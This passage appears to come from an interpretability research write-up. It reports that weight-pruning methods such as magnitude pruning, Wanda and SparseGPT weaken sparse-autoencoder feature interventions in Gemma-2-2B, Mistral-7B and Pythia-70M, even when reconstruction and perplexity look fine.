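Magnitude pruning hardly affects reconstruction but lowers the bias-removal score by 57% and the selectivity score by 79%. Someone who checked only reconstruction would conclude that the features still worked. Wanda, applied here to individual weights as designed, preserves the interventions much better.

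Gupte and colleagues attribute the difference to the average squared change that pruning makes to a layer's output. This explains why magnitude pruning, which ignores the inputs, does poorly, but it doesn't explain every difference. SparseGPT should come closest to minimising the change, yet Wanda has better intervention scores in these layers. The middle layers also lose the most even though pruning changes their own outputs the least, probably because damage from earlier layers carries through to them.

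Choosing by perplexity would again lead to a different method than choosing by intervention scores. With half of Gemma-2-2B's weights removed evenly across layers, SparseGPT had lower perplexity than Wanda (141 versus 212), but Wanda kept slightly more of both intervention scores when averaged over all layers.

The pattern doesn't hold in every model. In Mistral-7B, magnitude pruning left the bias-removal score unchanged, although that score is an average over only three layers. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, magnitude pruning gave the best selectivity score of the three methods. The experiments also cover only the removal of individual weights, and retraining the autoencoders on the pruned models might restore some of the lost effects. An editor who finds a useful feature or mask in the full model and then prunes it should repeat the intervention on the pruned copy.
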